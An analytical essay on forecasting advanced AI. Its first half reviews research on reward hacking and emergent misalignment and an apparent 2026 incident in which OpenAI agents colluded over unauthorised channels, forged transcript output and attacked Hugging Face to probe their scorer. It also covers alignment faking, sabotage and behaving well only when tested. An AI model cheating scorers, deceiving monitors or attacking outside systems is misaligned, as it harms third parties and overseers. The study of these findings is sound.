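Belrose and Pope also question whether a system has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many possible operations and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. A longer search would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, but it wouldn't lead the planner to blackmail the hospital's managers. They think the way to predict a system's conduct is to look at the behaviour in its training data. But they acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and forecasts about advanced AI depend heavily on the answer.

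### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. This is close to a description of the method, so it is about as well supported as any fact about training. It licenses the prediction that if a system finds a way to cheat that the scorer accepts, further training will usually make it cheat more. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. For example, a program that scores code by running tests may accept code that makes the tests stop early and report success.

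As with unintended goals, training scores don't show how a system will behave outside training. A system that has learned to fool one test might cheat only on that kind of test, on all tests, or in everything it does. The outcome depends on the training method's inductive bias, and experiments have begun to show which generalisations networks tend to learn.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The examples contained nothing else harmful. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time. The original model never did.

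The controls are more informative than the 20%, which depends on the choice of questions. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the broad misconduct almost disappeared, although the code was the same. So the model seems to have generalised from what the code suggested about the assistant's intentions. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the broader misconduct also appeared only after that phrase, so tests without it would have found nothing wrong.

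In that study, the researchers wrote the bad examples themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompts or through further training on documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct then spread beyond programming. In tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of its responses and tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time, though the researchers had not trained it to do either.

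These percentages show that worse conduct can follow once a model has learned to cheat on realistic tasks. They don't measure how often the problem would arise in normal training, since the model had help in learning to cheat. Later training on human feedback made the model behave well in some contexts, but the misconduct persisted in others.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. The model still cheated just as much, but the cheating no longer led to broader misconduct. This fits the result about the security class, because in both cases the same act had a different effect on the model when the context made it legitimate. A fact that would explain both results is that networks generalise from an act to the kind of character who would do it in that context.

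A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), gives this explanation weaker support. It repeated part of the Anthropic study outside a company's production training. Reward hacking again led to some misconduct, but the rates were low on every test except one, called Frame Colleague. The average rate of misconduct was highest when a prompt asked the model to hack, whereas Anthropic's result suggests that such a prompt should have reduced it. Because the rates were low and the error bars wide, this result hardly refutes inoculation prompting, but it is a good reason not to assume that the method will work in a different training setup.

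### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can break into programs. Each agent had to use one specified vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found that they could communicate by creating named folders in a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

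Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags, but the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a second check of their transcripts that would reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

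Much of what the agents did next was meant to fool a check that didn't exist. They built easier copies of their targets and tried to substitute them for the real ones. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of this trick. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it.

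The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns changed some decisions. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But such concerns rarely stopped the agents. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

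The incident resembles what one would predict from the experiments on reward hacking, but the investigators didn't examine how training had produced the agents' conduct. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. A drive for high scores also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success, because the results would help the others. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they volunteered.

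A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This explains most of what the agents did, but not the sacrifices.

The agents don't fit Carlsmith's description of schemers well. They tried to get passing scores on current tasks and seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, although they often discussed how to get past automated security checks. But Carlsmith also warned that a system that seeks only reward on the current task could fake good behaviour or even try to escape to get it. So evidence against scheming is not enough to predict that a system will be safe.

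The 700 attackers are much weaker evidence that such agents will break rules than 700 independent cases would be, because about 95% were copies of one research model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they read one another's messages. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because those on the board had usually been searching for ways to cheat on impossible tasks. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the attackers would have been 3.5% of them.

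The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read themselves. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The central finding doesn't depend on the exact figures. Researchers had not built the main model to show dangerous behaviour, so the incident shows that serious, coordinated misconduct can occur without an experiment designed to produce it. Some of the misconduct was predictable from facts about these particular models. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That record supported a prediction that they would do so again in July, but it gave much less reason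 to expect an attack on another company, which surprised even someone who studies such risks professionally.

Finding the cause would require deeper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside researchers need to be able to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI had deactivated the main research model after the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it or repeat the incident with it.

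### From present models to more capable ones

The results so far support the prediction that if developers train a system much like present ones on tasks where cheating is sometimes rewarded, it will probably learn to cheat on some of them, and its misconduct may spread. Whether this also holds for advanced AI depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

Greater capability could make a system's conduct better or worse. A more capable system would find more ways to fool a scorer, and could do more damage with them. It might also better understand what its developers wanted. Carlsmith expects the risk of scheming to rise with capability, because stronger systems would have a better chance of escaping and coordinating with one another. The Anthropic and UK studies used different models and different training tasks, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of capability.

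A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same tasks, with the same flaws in the scoring, and measure how far the misconduct spreads in each. The researchers could then predict how far it would spread in a larger model before training it. DeepMind tested its advice on model size in a similar way when it trained Chinchilla. A successful prediction would be some evidence that the relationship extends beyond the models already measured, at least for models trained the same way.

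Changes in the training method are harder to allow for. Inoculation prompting changes only what developers tell the model about its task, yet in Anthropic's study it greatly changed how the model behaved in other situations. If such a small change matters, a rate measured under one method is a poor guide to the rate under another. Advanced AI may learn from tasks that last months, or from working with thousands of other agents. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments whenever developers adopted a method like these, and find out which features of the training make misconduct spread.

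A system's ability to recognise tests raises a different problem, because it affects the measurements themselves. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the situations that it takes to be real and in none of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate of misconduct is

10% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5%

which is a twentieth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Without that problem, 3,000 independent tests with no misconduct would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the true rate is below 0.1%. With it, they support only a claim about situations that look like tests to the system.

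The trigger phrase in the experiment with insecure code shows that a model can behave well in one context and badly in another. Researchers could look for the same pattern by comparing a system's conduct in obvious tests with its conduct in situations that it has good reason to think are real. They could also look for internal activity that indicates the system has recognised a test, and check whether suppressing that activity changes what it does. If its conduct stayed the same across all these conditions, test results would support predictions about ordinary use much better.

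The agents that attacked Hugging Face were poor at judging how OpenAI was scoring them, and their written reasoning showed much of what they were trying to do. A more capable system might judge its scoring better and reveal less of its aims in its written reasoning. A clean test record would therefore be weaker evidence of good conduct for that system than for present ones, unless researchers could show in some other way that it couldn't tell tests from real use.

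## Why forecasters who share the evidence disagree

People who read the same reports about AI disagree by decades about when it will do most intellectual work. On Norton's theory, this is unsurprising in a young field, because forecasters who start from different provisional hypotheses can each reason well from the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Norton's fullest example is the stock market, where rival methods of prediction have competed for decades even though it is easy to check whether a price rose.

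### Four ways to predict share prices

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton describes four systems for predicting prices. He treats each as a small inductive logic, with a founding hypothesis that warrants its users' inferences:

| System | Founding hypothesis | Typical inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental analysis | Each share has an intrinsic value, and its price eventually moves towards it | A share priced well below its value will rise |
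| Technical analysis | Traders' psychology leaves recurring patterns in price charts | Three peaks with the middle one highest mean that the price will fall |
| Random walk | Price changes are independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean and variance | Past prices don't show whether the price will rise or fall |
| Fractal analysis | Price changes follow the same statistical rules over days, months and years | The direction is unpredictable, but the risk of very large changes follows a pattern |

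The last two systems, random walks and fractal analysis, have largely merged. In the simplest random walk, a change of six standard deviations or more happens about once in 500 million changes, or once in two million years of daily trading. Real markets crash far more often. Benoit Mandelbrot, who developed fractal analysis, used distributions in which doubling the size of a large change makes it at most four times rarer. Random-walk theorists could accept such distributions if the data supported them, and Mandelbrot agreed that nobody could usefully predict prices.

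The other systems still conflict. In 1984 Warren Buffett pointed to nine funds that had beaten the market for long periods by looking for underpriced shares. A random-walk theorist can reply that, with so many funds, some will do well by luck. Buffett answered that he had picked these investors before their success, in most cases over 15 years earlier. Norton argues that both sides are disagreeing about facts, so further investigation could settle the matter.

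He also argues that the competition is unstable, because each success makes the next inference easier and so a small lead grows. Suppose researchers show that successive changes in one share's price are almost independent. If the same mechanisms move the prices of other shares, the result supports independence for those shares too, and weakens technical analysis for them as well. Norton thinks Darwin's theory gained on its rival in this way. Each odd feature it explained, such as the webbed feet of geese that live on land, made the separate creation of species harder to believe.

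Yet the rivalry over share prices has lasted for decades, and Norton sees little hope that it will end. He suggests that new traders keep arriving who know only one system, and that experts are too attached to their own methods. Both would explain why people ignore evidence, so they don't refute his claim about what the evidence would support, but they mean his argument can't predict when a dispute will end. Norton also assumes that the same mechanisms operate across the market. If the rivals dispute that too, a success in one part of the market need not count as evidence about any other.

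### Four hypotheses about AI

Norton doesn't discuss AI forecasting, but his scheme fits it fairly well. Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that whatever produced the recent rate of progress will keep producing it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several extrapolations to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress gave a date before the end of 2027, while extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

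This hypothesis would be weakened if the curve clearly bent while investment kept growing, or if the curve turned out to measure the wrong thing. Naam claims to have evidence that it does measure the wrong thing. He reports that AI systems complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both lengths doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by only 20 months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore matters more than its present size.

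The AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' forecasting group, also has a model of research feedback, founded on the hypothesis that AI will speed up AI research enough to keep raising the pace of progress. The group now thinks the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be AI doing a growing share of research at the leading companies while their systems improve no faster.

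People who see AI as a normal technology think the limits on its effects lie mostly outside AI systems. In September 2026 Narayanan predicted that even automating every task in most intellectual jobs would cause no sudden break, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. His precedent is software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. A company whose pace doubled repeatedly as its staff did less and less of the work between tasks would be strong evidence against his prediction.

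Sceptics of language models base their predictions on claims about the technology. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that predicting text does not give a system the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that neural networks are unreliable outside their training data and need explicit symbolic reasoning as well. Both predict that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Reliable success at unfamiliar, open-ended work would undermine this prediction. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is some evidence against it, since that benchmark tests unfamiliar tasks. A sceptic can reply that current systems are no longer just language models, because they also use reinforcement learning and outside tools. That reply may be correct, but it makes the original prediction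 harder to test.

### The events they predict

Some of these forecasts concern different events. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predicted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when AI would be able to automate coding, a much smaller task than doing every office job. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding event.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
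|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
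| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy and society | Decades |

An automated researcher could arrive in 2027 and the economic transformation could still take decades, so those two forecasts don't conflict. The forecasts in the third and fourth rows do conflict, because they concern similar events. The experts' median probability that AGI will arrive before 2100 was 80%, and their median date if it does was 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from a panel don't combine exactly. Lifland and colleagues give a similar probability for a date more than twenty years earlier.

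The expert panel has no founding hypothesis, because its members may each have a different one. A pooled forecast needs some other warranting fact, such as a good record on similar questions. Pooling also works well only if the members' errors are fairly independent. If each member's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n members has a standard deviation of

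s √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For a panel of 100 members, the standard error of the average forecast is a tenth of s, the standard deviation of a single member's error, if the errors are independent, but 71% of s if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a sign of shared error. The same arithmetic applies to the most alarmed forecasters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

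### Track records

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often. In early 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought. Another was a change of judgment, as Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one. With his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

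By August the group was less willing to rely on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added estimates based on engineers' productivity and companies' revenue, and their forecast dates hardly changed. Kokotajlo put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

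From METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November. How bad a miss this was depends on METR's figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

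1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

But METR's plausible range starts at 1.3, which would make AI's contribution only 1.24. That would match the forecast of researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to thezvi, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Greenblatt (2025) had also checked an earlier expectation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalling that some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 had seemed reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR later estimated GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours. An early 2026 post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The prediction still has a year left to come true, and METR's horizon estimates have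 become too imprecise to test it well.

The track record of the original *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depends heavily on the measure used. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's speedup of research is now five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam estimates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than a hundred. Sceptics and proponents of the normal-technology view have made fewer dated, numerical predictions, so they have had fewer chances to be clearly wrong.

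After the miss, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched their 1.7-fold estimate. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those histories was February 2027. Using new evidence this way is reasonable if the model is right and the world is one of its less likely cases, but much less reasonable if the equations are wrong. A result with a probability below 4% is some reason to suspect the equations. The group considered that possibility but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

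### Whether the views are converging

Forecasters who extrapolate trends and those who model feedback are converging, as the random-walk and fractal theorists did. They use similar data, and the AI Futures Project now uses both methods. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. That disagreement is small compared with the one with Narayanan. According to Mother Jones, some observers who used to be more sceptical of AI risks have also partly changed their minds.

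The wider dispute shows little sign of ending, partly because the two sides trust different evidence. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as normal look to markets, while those who expect extraordinary effects listen to people in the industry. Outsiders also can't see all the evidence about Anthropic's progress, because the company redacts some of it.

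Even the published evidence can be read in different ways. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's faster progress to its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's view that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, since a company can also spend more on experiments and staff. Anthropic's records of how it used its chips would help to settle the question.

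A more important obstacle, it seems to me, is that METR's result concerns well-specified tasks. It counts heavily against Narayanan's view only if progress on such tasks carries over to the work between them, which Narayanan denies. The assumption that it carries over corresponds to Norton's assumption that the same mechanisms move prices across the market. As long as forecasters disagree about whether progress carries over, one side's successes won't spread in the way Norton's argument requires. Studies of whole research projects, including how researchers choose questions and judge results, would test this directly.

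### What "30% by 2028" could rest on

Forecasts about AI are often stated as probabilities. Norton denies that all uncertainty is probabilistic, but accepts probabilities where facts about a domain make them suitable. Weather forecasters can have such facts. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is well supported if it has rained on about 30% of the many days that got that forecast, and the weather works as it did before. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions of a superhuman AI researcher.

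A simulation can produce a probability without facts to support it. The program draws each uncertain quantity from a range, repeats the calculation many times, and counts how often the event happens by 2028. If it happens in 30% of the runs, that figure accurately describes the program and the ranges its users chose. It supports a claim about the world only if the equations are roughly right and the ranges have some factual basis.

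Bayesians reply that a probability can express a degree of belief without being based on a frequency. Their best-known argument concerns betting. Suppose someone is 30% confident that an event will happen and 80% confident that it won't. She should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, and $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $110 and gets back $100 whatever happens. To avoid guaranteed losses of this kind, her degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability.

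This argument assumes that she has one fair price for each bet, at which she would either buy or sell. Someone who knows little might pay at most $10 for the first ticket but refuse to sell one for less than $60. Nobody can force a certain loss on her, and no single probability represents her state of mind. Bayesians can answer that a government has to act anyway. But if a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 5%, the government needs only a good reason to think the risk is above 5%.

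Bayesians could also claim to explain Norton's instability. By their rule, a forecaster who had given METR's result a probability of 40% would improve their odds tenfold against a rival who had given it 4%, and repeated successes would multiply that advantage. But the calculation requires each hypothesis to give the evidence a definite probability, and nobody can say what probability "AI is a normal technology" gives to a doubling of Anthropic's pace.

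The better argument for using numbers is that they make forecasts easier to score. A single outcome is only weak evidence of who predicts better. If one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 60%, the outcome favours the second by two to one if the event happens, and the first by 1.75 to one if it doesn't. Scores over hundreds of questions show who predicts well.

A single figure can also hide the reasoning behind it. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that research feedback is strong. If it is, he gives the event a 60% chance of happening by 2028, and if it isn't, he gives it no chance, so his overall forecast is 30%. A second forecaster ignores feedback and also arrives at 30%, because she is very unsure how long present trends will take to produce the event. Proof that feedback is weak should reduce the first forecast to zero and leave the second unchanged.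 A probability is therefore worth giving, but readers also need to know the hypothesis it rests on so they can revise it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, whose 1934 textbook is the classic of fundamental analysis, argued that no method of reading charts could keep working once people knew about it. If traders learn that prices rise after New Year's Day, they will buy before Christmas, and the rise will come early. Norton finds such arguments impressive but not decisive, because they depend on assumptions about traders that investigation could show to be false.

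A forecast of dangerous AI can also make itself false by persuading people to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

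A trader who acts alone on a reliable pattern makes money and helps to remove the pattern, but an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. A forecast of rapid progress can even help bring that progress about by attracting investment or making competitors hurry. Publishing the evidence for a forecast may have the same effect, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report.

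So far, incidents seem to have slowed development more than forecasts have. Anthropic was speeding up when Amodei, its chief executive, made his call. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models because agents had again gone beyond what it allowed them to do online. Forecasts may have made OpenAI readier to react, but nobody has shown that they did.

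Forecasters can allow for a slowdown by making their predictions conditional on no slowdown, as the AI Futures Project does. Anyone who wants an overall forecast then also needs the probability of a slowdown. If an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would certainly prevent it, its overall chance is 42%. Forecasters also have to say precisely, in advance, what would count as a slowdown, or they can blame one for almost any missed date. A two-week pause at one company probably isn't a "substantial deliberate slowdown", but a six-month pause at two of the leading companies might be.
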